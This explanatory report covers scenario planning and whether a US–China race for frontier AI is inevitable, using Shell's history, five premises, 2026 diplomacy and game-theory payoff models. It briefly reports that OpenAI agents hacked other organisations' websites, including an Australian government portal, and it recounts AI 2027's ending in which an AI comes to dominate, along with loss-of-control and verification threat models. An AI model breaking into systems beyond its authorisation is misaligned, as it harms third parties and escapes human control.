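# Scenario planning for AI competition: is an arms race inevitable, and how are the alternatives built?

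## What is scenario planning, and what does it mean to call an AI race inevitable?

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future. Planners describe several ways events could unfold and work out how a strategy would fare in each. Military strategists developed it during the Cold War, oil companies and government agencies took it up later, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Much of this research concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the effort to build their successors.

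Many American officials and executives speak of a race with China for frontier AI as a settled fact. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in the technology, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Some go further and believe that no other course was ever possible. Scenario planning can help examine this belief by describing in detail futures in which the race never starts, or starts and then stops. Anyone who believes the race was inevitable has to explain what is wrong with each of them.

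### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one possible future, which need not be the most likely one. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged" and says that scenarios are not predictive devices.

A forecast gives the probability of an event, and people can score it once they know the outcome. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance that Washington and Beijing will sign a binding limit on frontier AI before 2030 scores 0.04 if they don't sign one and 0.64 if they do. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything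 always scores 0.25. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, cites a score of 0.207 for AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which is slightly better than that baseline. Nobody can score a scenario this way, because its writer does not give it a probability.

Scenarios differ in the questions they address. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a much-cited typology, separates studies of what will happen, what can happen, and how someone could reach a chosen target. Studies of what will happen are close to forecasts, and the paper acknowledges that early scenario writers would not have called them scenarios. The other two kinds are more relevant to this report.

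An exploratory scenario starts from the present and describes what could follow. Convergence Analysis gives the example of the economist Korinek's three futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI): business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A normative scenario starts from a desired outcome and describes the steps that would lead to it. AI governance researchers write "theories of victory" this way, starting from a world that has avoided catastrophe and describing how it did so, for instance through strong international regulation.

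A single exploratory story can also branch into different endings. *AI 2027*, a widely read narrative about the near future of AI, has two. According to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, safety rules lead to a beneficent AI in "Slowdown", while an AI system ends up dominating everything in "Race". The event or decision where two such stories diverge is called a branch point. Branch points are important in this kind of writing because they show which choice the author thinks the outcome depends on.

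### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, pioneered scenario planning. He published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960 and by 1962 had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*. The book contained a series of hypothetical wars, with casualty estimates and, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, accounts of how survivors would live and rebuild. Kahn had no past nuclear exchanges between two armed powers to extrapolate from, so the Hudson text recommends scenarios as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. Convergence Analysis sees the same shortage in AI, because no one can work out a base rate for surviving the arrival of transformative AI by counting how often humanity has survived it before.

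The method entered business through Royal Dutch/Shell. In 1965 the company introduced a system for planning six years ahead on the assumption that conditions would stay much the same. Internal studies of the year 2000 then suggested that the oil market would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, a change the system could not account for. Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who had run planning at Shell's French company, and Edward Newland took turns leading the search for a better approach (Harvard Business Review, 2013).

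Wack (1985) argues in *Scenarios* that managers come to trust forecasts because they are usually right, but that forecasts fail when the world changes, which is when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. Wack did not think better forecasters would solve this problem.

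Wack's first attempt at an alternative disappointed him. In France he combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether the government would open up the oil market, into four scenarios that were tidy but that nobody could use. The work became useful when the planners stopped combining unknowns and studied what each oil producer wanted. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could sensibly spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran had good reason to push for higher prices instead of higher output because its reserves would begin to fall. Wack used such interests to identify what he called predetermined elements, events that have already occurred but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, people can predict that a flood will reach the towns downstream within days.

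In September 1972, Shell's top managers saw two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the B family, there was enough oil, and the planners wrote these scenarios largely to show what such optimism would require. They nicknamed one of them the "three-miracles" scenario because it depended on three unlikely conditions. First, there had to be very large discoveries in every oil province at once, though Shell's own staff put the chance at 30 percent for each province individually. Second, producing countries had to drain their reserves to suit their customers. Third, there could be no wars or accidents in the region, because there would be no spare capacity to cover them.

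Wack admits that in the months after that presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. So in 1973 the planners wrote a new set to change how managers saw the oil market. It treated a disruption as certain and left open only when it would come, how far prices would rise and how governments and companies would react. By his account, this set won managers over, and the embargo that autumn, which came earlier than in the A family of scenarios, convinced any who still doubted. Wack was describing his own department, however, and the 2013 history makes a more modest claim, that the team foresaw the decade's turmoil "to some extent".

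The Shell story does not obviously favour people who think the AI race is avoidable, because the planners began with several futures and ended up convinced that one development was coming whatever anyone did. They tested an alternative by writing it out, listing everything it needed, and checking whether anything on the list would take a miracle. Critics of the AI race have to test a peaceful future in the same way, and people who believe in the race have to test the race too.

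### Competition, race and arms race

An AI race, as the term is used here, is competition in which each side moves faster than it otherwise would because it fears the other will get there first. Companies often compete without racing in this sense. The firms that sell AI seek profit, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of how they are doing. Whether they are racing is harder to observe, because it depends on what they would have done without a rival. A laboratory that releases a model in March, for example, is racing only if it would otherwise have waited until June and tested more. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) also distinguishes an actual race from the rhetoric of one, and considers the dangers of both.

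"Arms race" has a narrower meaning in the study of war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. It requires two or more nations of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign policies, to increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25.

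Military AI fell far short of Wallace's threshold. One estimate for fiscal year 2020 put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at 5 billion dollars, about 0.7 percent of its budget. This share can't be compared directly with the threshold, which is a growth rate, but even doubling AI spending in a single year would have increased the Pentagon's total budget by only 0.7 percent. In a later interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition". These figures do not rule out an AI race in the wider sense. Most of the money in AI is private and most of it does not buy weapons, so a test based on military budgets would miss a race between laboratories.

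### Five premises

People who call the race unavoidable seldom spell out the whole argument. It needs something like the following.

- Prize: whoever builds very advanced AI first gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
- Rival: the other side is racing for that prize.
- Control: the winner can control what it builds.
- Verification: no agreement to hold back could be checked.
- Progress: capability keeps rising fast enough to be worth racing for.

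If all of these are true, the conclusion looks hard to avoid, because each side wants the prize, believes it could keep it, knows the other is pursuing it too, and can't rely on the other's promise to wait.

In its full form, the prize premise is that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to all rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of Washington's alarm to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) relays President Trump's version, that "whoever wins AI wins". Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, answer that knowledge leaks to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a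 comparable model four months later, since o1 had shown that the approach was worth the money. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last, as in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print advanced chips. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself might compound a lead faster than rivals could copy it, though they expect diminishing returns. The premise depends largely on whether they are right about the returns to self-improvement.

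The rival premise usually takes the form "if we slow down, China won't", as the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin words it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Graylin dismisses it as "complete BS". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepts it. He said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The next section examines the empirical question of whether China is racing for the same thing.

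The control premise usually goes unstated, and it is in tension with the prize premise because control becomes less safe to assume as the prize becomes more decisive. The largest prize that anyone describes is superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why a technology powerful enough to sweep aside industry, alliances and armies should remain under the control of the government that built it. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has openly acknowledged the trade-off and favored speed, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match its owners'.

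Whether two sides that would both prefer to stop can do so depends on verification. A passage from *AI 2027* quoted by Perry World House raises this problem for a joint halt to research: "How could such an agreement be monitored and enforced?" *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game about advanced AI and reports that even when players agreed to slow down, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. This is evidence about how people behave when they cannot observe each other's research, but it does not settle whether inspectors could be given a way to verify a halt.

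The premise of continued progress matters because a stalled technology gives nobody much to race for, and it fails in Korinek's business-as-usual scenario. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI performance has tended to rise with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying those resources, not just adding to them. Progress can remain steady as long as chips, electricity and money keep multiplying, or better methods make up the difference, so the premise depends partly on investment and electricity supply.

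### Inevitable and likely

An AI race is inevitable if it happens in every credible future, and likely if the futures in which it happens have most of the probability. A single credible future without a race is enough to refute the claim that a race is inevitable, but not the claim that it is likely, because a race could still have a 95 percent chance of happening.

Hudson Institute asks that a credible scenario start from a reasonable version of the present and that its decision-makers behave as real ones probably would. It also warns against admitting only the most conventional stories, since history regularly produces sequences of events that observers would have thought absurd. These requirements leave room for honest disagreement over whether a given peaceful future is credible.

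A scenario must do more than negate one of the premises. Governments act on what they believe, and leaders who wrongly expect a lasting prize will race for it just as hard as leaders who are right. So the scenario must also show the people in it learning that the premise is false, or doubting it enough to change course. For the same reason, the probability that all five premises are true is not the probability of a race. If the premises were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, but governments could still race over a false premise they believed. The premises are also not independent, since faster progress, for example, makes the prize look bigger.

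People flatly assert that an AI race is inevitable less often than the general mood suggests. Hegseth comes close with "military AI is going to be a race". In the best-known statement, a 2015 open letter quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, AI and robotics researchers wrote that if any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Their claim was conditional, and they wrote the letter because they thought governments could still choose not to push ahead.

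Gruetzemacher and colleagues deny that an AI race is inevitable. Despite the deception they observed in their games, they conclude from them that "there is no predetermined path that AI technology is bound to follow". Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that American laboratories are helping to create the rival they warn about, because Chinese leaders who believed their talk of permanent dominance would have strong reason to speed up. Werner also believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, so she accepts much of the prize premise while rejecting the conclusion that a race is inevitable.

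Whether a government calls the race inevitable or only likely also affects its policy. If it thinks the race is inevitable, it only has to decide how to win, and it will see money spent on inspection methods or talks with the other side as wasted. If the race is only likely, the same spending might help prevent it, and officials have to ask how large the chance of avoiding it is and how much it would cost to raise that chance.

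## Are the United States and China in fact racing?

The United States and China can be rivals without being in an AI race, and the evidence that they are racing is indirect. It consists of what their leaders say, what they fund, how they try to hold each other back, and how they respond to proposals to slow down. Far more of this evidence concerns the United States than China.

### How the race story spread

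American fears of losing a race date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to an article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, then compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been worried about such talk for years, but in 2018 he and Cave also thought it reflected real changes, since China was announcing ambitious goals and companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers.

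Technology companies found the story of a race with China useful. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

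The restrictions on selling chips to China have a partly separate origin. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, traces them to researchers who wanted to limit access to computing power to prevent the misuse of advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022, the focus narrowed to China. In 2021, a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, was among the officials behind the rules that the Biden administration issued in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out a month later, senior officials grew more worried about AGI, and many people in Washington came to believe in the prize and to expect AGI to arrive soon and suddenly.

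Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, changed his emphasis over the same years. In 2017 he warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024 he was proposing that democracies build quickly together while denying their rivals the best chips.

Zuckerberg wanted to avoid regulation and Wang was selling to the Pentagon, so their warnings are weak evidence about China, though they could still be true. The officials and researchers who feared what an authoritarian government might do with AGI are harder to dismiss, and Transformer's article accepts that some advocates of the race story are sincere. The history explains why Washington believes in the race, but judging whether that belief is right requires evidence about China.

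### What China is trying to build

China aims to be a world leader in AI by 2030, but that goal does not specify what it wants to lead in. A country could lead by building the most capable model, or by getting good, cheap models into more factories, hospitals and offices than any other country. The second does not require superintelligence, and a country pursuing it loses little if its models are a few months behind.

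Specialists disagree about which of these China is pursuing. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, all the companies that develop China's most advanced models are civilian, have little or no connection to the military, and concentrate on civilian uses. Its author has also written with Alvin Wang Graylin, the executive who strongly dismissed the rival premise, so the two are not independent sources. By contrast, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that the People's Liberation Army wants AI so that its commanders can decide faster than their opponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* helped popularise the idea of a race, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up to AGI".

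These claims conflict less than they seem to. Civilian companies can build models that an army later adopts, as happens in the United States. Faster battlefield decisions do not require superintelligence. Aschenbrenner was making a prediction, which implies that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet recognized the importance of superintelligence in 2024.

Chinese companies' products fit the idea that they want their models to be widely used. Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, made up 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, a larger share than American models, according to figures that Kumari takes from *Fortune*. The measurement company Larridin found that several Chinese models could handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American models, though American models were still better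 at the hardest tasks. But a laboratory with too few chips would probably produce similar models whatever its ambitions, because it would have to make them efficient. The United States has 74 percent of the world's computing power for AI, according to a White House estimate also cited by *Fortune*. Chinese companies may be selling cheap models because they prefer to, or because they can't yet build the most expensive ones.

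Their chip purchases are a little more informative. The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chip industry, in which it was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, China is accepting slower progress now to become independent later, which would be an odd choice if it expected one country to win everything within a few years. But Bessent is a party to the dispute, and Chinese companies have other ways to get computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing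 power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

The evidence does not show that China's leaders have ordered a sprint to superintelligence, though it doesn't rule one out. Americans who oppose slowing down need only believe that Chinese laboratories would keep going if American ones stopped, and would soon catch up. That weaker claim is much easier to support, but it is a reason to protect a lead, which does not always require going as fast as possible.

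### The evidence for a race

American leaders speak as if they are racing. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Bessent described an "SI race" the same day and said "We must stay ahead." Vice President Vance has raised the fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

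Some policy follows the same reasoning. Arbel and Tokson note that Trump began his term by rescinding an order that required AI companies to report basic safety information, and that industry groups later cited the race when they lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. This comes close to meeting the definition of a race, since safety rules can take time to satisfy and people cited a rival as the reason to do without them. But Trump and the industry might have opposed the rules even if China had no AI companies.

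Export controls are ambiguous evidence of a race. The United States has tightened them repeatedly since 2022. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, though by late 2026 it was licensing the more advanced H200. On 16 November 2026 it imposed new restrictions that also cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. These controls are clearly meant to hold China back, but a country that slows its rival can also take more time itself. Amodei favours them partly for this reason. He thinks stricter controls, along with better protection against theft, could widen the American lead over the next three to five years, and that the size of this lead limits how much American companies can slow down.

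China's response to the November rules was restrained. Its Commerce Ministry said the rules violated the understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. Then, on 24 November, it extended the suspension of its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. Xi also has domestic reasons to keep relations calm before a party congress in 2027. Still, if China's government were convinced that these chips would decide who dominates the world, it would have had a strong reason to retaliate at once.

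American companies' heavy investment in data centres is weaker evidence of a race with China than people often assume. The companies would want many of those data centres even without China, to serve customers and compete with each other. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading laboratories change places in the rankings almost every month. American companies may well be in a race with each other that would continue if every Chinese laboratory closed.

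The idea of a race seems urgent because the gap between the two countries' best models is small. American companies are months ahead, according to *Fortune* as cited by Kumari, so the United States could lose its lead if it paused for a year. The gap could be small because both countries are developing AI as fast as they can, or because the one behind is copying the one ahead.

### Finish lines and leaks

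Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is the wrong word because a race has a finish line and a competition over AI would not. The space race, to which the White House's AI Action Plan compares AI, had a recognisable end when Americans landed on the Moon. In AI, whoever was ahead would have to keep working to stay there. Arbel and Tokson say a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think officials should say so publicly if that is what they mean by winning.

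This is a good objection to talk of winning, but it does not show that nobody is racing. Countries have run arms races with no finish line because each feared being behind at a dangerous moment. The argument is also weaker for superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson accept that the advantages of having it could be enormous, but reply that deploying it before anyone can make it safe would be reckless. That is a reason not to race, but someone who believes in the race could accept it and still worry that China will race anyway.

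Their other main argument is that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up the followers. Their best example is DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1. Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on top of Llama, which Meta had released openly, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how R1 had been made so capable. Laboratories can also learn from a model they cannot download by training their own on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, did this to its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson also expect theft to increase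 if the two governments do start racing, since AI models are kept in networked commercial data centres, which are easier targets than classified nuclear facilities.

If followers depend on copying the leader, the leader loses less ground by slowing down than it seems to. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind and can advance as fast as the Americans by copying them, but only half as fast on their own. If the Americans stop for a year, the Chinese spend the first six months catching up. In the next six months there is nothing new to copy, so they gain only three months' worth of progress. They end the year three months ahead, whereas a rival that didn't need to copy would be six months ahead.

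The example also shows the limit of the argument, because the United States loses its lead either way. Anyone who thinks that being three months behind could be fatal would reject a year's pause for that reason alone. Some advantages are also harder to copy than others. A company can learn a training method from a paper or a former employee, but knowledge alone won't give it a large data centre full of advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson believe that o1 shifted the contest toward clever methods and away from sheer computing power, which made it easier for Chinese laboratories to compete. If computing power becomes decisive again, the leader's work will help its followers less.

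### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei looked for a way to exercise restraint within these limits. According to Kumari, he wants companies to leave enough time between advances to improve their safeguards and let independent evaluators check whether they work, but he does not propose to halt the training of new models. Under his three-stage plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate with other companies in democratic countries. Eventually, governments worldwide, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate.

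Amodei's essay appeared after a series of accidents. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into other organisations' websites, including an Australian government data portal, and Anthropic had trouble with a model called Mythos during testing. The reason to slow down was therefore the behaviour of the companies' own systems. China enters Amodei's argument only as a limit on how much to slow down. He believes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could pass them and create a serious national security risk.

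Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, shared much of the concern. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems, or that one person or company could gain too much power through them, and he said safety techniques needed to stay ahead of what models can do. Trump opposed slowing down because he did not want to lose the American lead. Both Trump and Amodei want the United States to stay ahead, but Amodei thinks it can use some of its lead to make AI safer, while Trump wants to protect the lead itself.

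Amodei also ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on particular dangerous uses of AI would be easiest. Joint testing for severe risks would be harder, then a global body to set standards, and then perhaps a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He considers a broad limit on the pace of development much harder than any of these, because a country could gain so much by cheating. He thinks an agreement needs either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating would not give a country a decisive military advantage.

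### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, China's Commerce Ministry announced in a statement reported by Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, chaired the dialogue. At a summit in Washington the same month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry used the term "AI".

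The incident channel is a response to accidents more than to competition. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure on their own, Beijing would need a way to learn that Washington had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the channel is only useful if both sides know when to use it, and in September they had not settled that. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a Chinese commentary account, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been too short and that the specifics would have to wait until November. The article suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly,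 what it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

Chinese officials also want a wider forum. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments might still be able to reach an agreement with each other where a global one is not possible, but they do not seem to want the same kind of institution.

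In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described what he expected from the next round. Besides the incident channel, he hoped to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices would not oblige any company to follow them. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

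Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese account was more general. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control".

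This understanding is the most specific result of the year's diplomacy, but it is still vague. VOA reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Even Bessent's description leaves its scope unclear, since "any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions". A commander who takes ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is also involved in the decision. Liao's point about the Chinese army is relevant here because an army that wants AI so it can decide faster has a reason to make the human part of the decision as short as possible.

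Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate regulation for safety, though he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. The new chip restrictions came out three days before the meeting. None of the measures the two leaders announced limits how fast either country may develop AI.

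The dialogue due in November was a separate meeting between officials. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as forthcoming. It remains unconfirmed whether the dialogue took place as planned or produced anything. The presidents expect to meet again in December at a Group of 20 summit in Florida.

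Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He suggests that Trump was willing to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If so, a strong new Chinese model could end that willingness just when an agreement would matter more. For now, the two countries are still competing, but they have agreed to talk and, in principle, to warn each other about accidents.

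## When is racing each side's best choice?

The talks between Washington and Beijing left both governments free to develop AI as fast as they like. Whether either would gain by slowing down depends partly on what the other does. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such decisions. Game theorists list each side's options, score how good every combination of choices would be for each side, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. People who say that slowing down is too risky for anyone usually have in mind a game called the prisoner's dilemma.

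### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In it, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. So both betray, although both would be better off if both stayed silent.

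Building nuclear weapons can work the same way. In a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher supposes that a bomb costs 1 to build and that a country that has one alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither country builds, each gets 0. If both build, each gets −1. Building brings a country 1 instead of 0 if its rival is unarmed, and −1 instead of −2 if its rival is armed. Each country therefore builds, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 0.

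In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each goes after the stag if confident of the other's help and otherwise settles for a rabbit. The game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they cooperate. Some writers call this a trust dilemma or a coordination game. The forum post gives the use of nuclear weapons as an example. A country that strikes first suffers retaliation, so it would rather have peace, but if war is coming anyway, it would rather strike first than second.

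In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so the promise is worth little unless someone can enforce it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the promise as long as it believes the other will.

### One contest, several games

The same contest can be either game, depending on how likely the racers are to keep control of what they build. The following example is not from any of the published models, and its numbers are made up. Two countries each decide, once and at the same time, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back.

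- If both hold back, each gets 0.
- If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gets 10 and the other loses 10.
- If both race and control holds, each is equally likely to gain or lose 10, so each gets 0 on average.
- If anyone loses control, both countries lose 40.

Let p be the chance that control holds if one country races, and q the chance that it holds if both do. q is plausibly lower, since rivals in a hurry take less care. If one country races alone, it gets 10p − 40(1 − p) on average, and the other gets −10p − 40(1 − p). If both race, each gets −40(1 − q) on average.

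Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.8. If the rival holds back, racing brings 9 − 4 = 5 and holding back brings 0. If the rival races, racing brings −40 × 0.2 = −8 and holding back brings −9 − 4 = −13. Racing is better either way, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get −8 each, although each would get 0 if both held back.

Now suppose control is less likely, with p at 0.7 and q at 0.6. Racing alone gives 7 − 12 = −5, which is worse than the 0 each side gets if both hold back. Against a rival that races, racing gives −16 and holding back gives −7 − 12 = −19. Each side does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

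If p falls to 0.4 and q to 0.2, a country that races alone gets 4 − 24 = −20. If its rival races, it gets −32 by racing too and −4 − 24 = −28 by holding back. It should then hold back even if it is certain its rival is racing, because joining in would make a disaster much more likely.

| Chance of control with one racer and with two | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
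| 0.9 and 0.8 | Race 5, hold back 0 | Race −8, hold back −13 | Race |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | Race −5, hold back 0 | Race −16, hold back −19 | Copy the rival |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | Race −20, hold back 0 | Race −32, hold back −28 | Hold back |

With these payoffs, racing alone is worthwhile only if p is above 0.8. Racing against a racer is worthwhile only if q is more than three quarters of p. A fourth result is possible if, for example, p is 0.9 and q is 0.6. Racing alone still brings 5, but racing against a racer brings −16, which is worse than the −13 from holding back. Each country then does better by racing only if the other holds back, a situation game theorists call chicken.

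Someone who says that a country must race whatever its rival does is also claiming that control of AI is likely to hold, or that losing control would not be much worse than losing the race. Showing that the rival is racing is therefore not enough to justify racing.

The example assumes that two equally strong countries choose only once between racing and holding back, with no option in between. It also assumes that both know p and q, which nobody knows in reality. Holding back counts as 0, as if a slower country would get no benefit from AI. The example treats each country as a single decision-maker, although the head of an AI company may gain from a race that is bad for the country. Researchers have built models that drop some of these assumptions.

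### More racers and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster. The smaller µ is, the less capability matters and the more a team can gain by reducing safety. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which runs from 0, when they don't care who wins, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

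When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk is zero for two teams but 60 percent for five. If the five teams' enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 20 percent. The paper therefore advises building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

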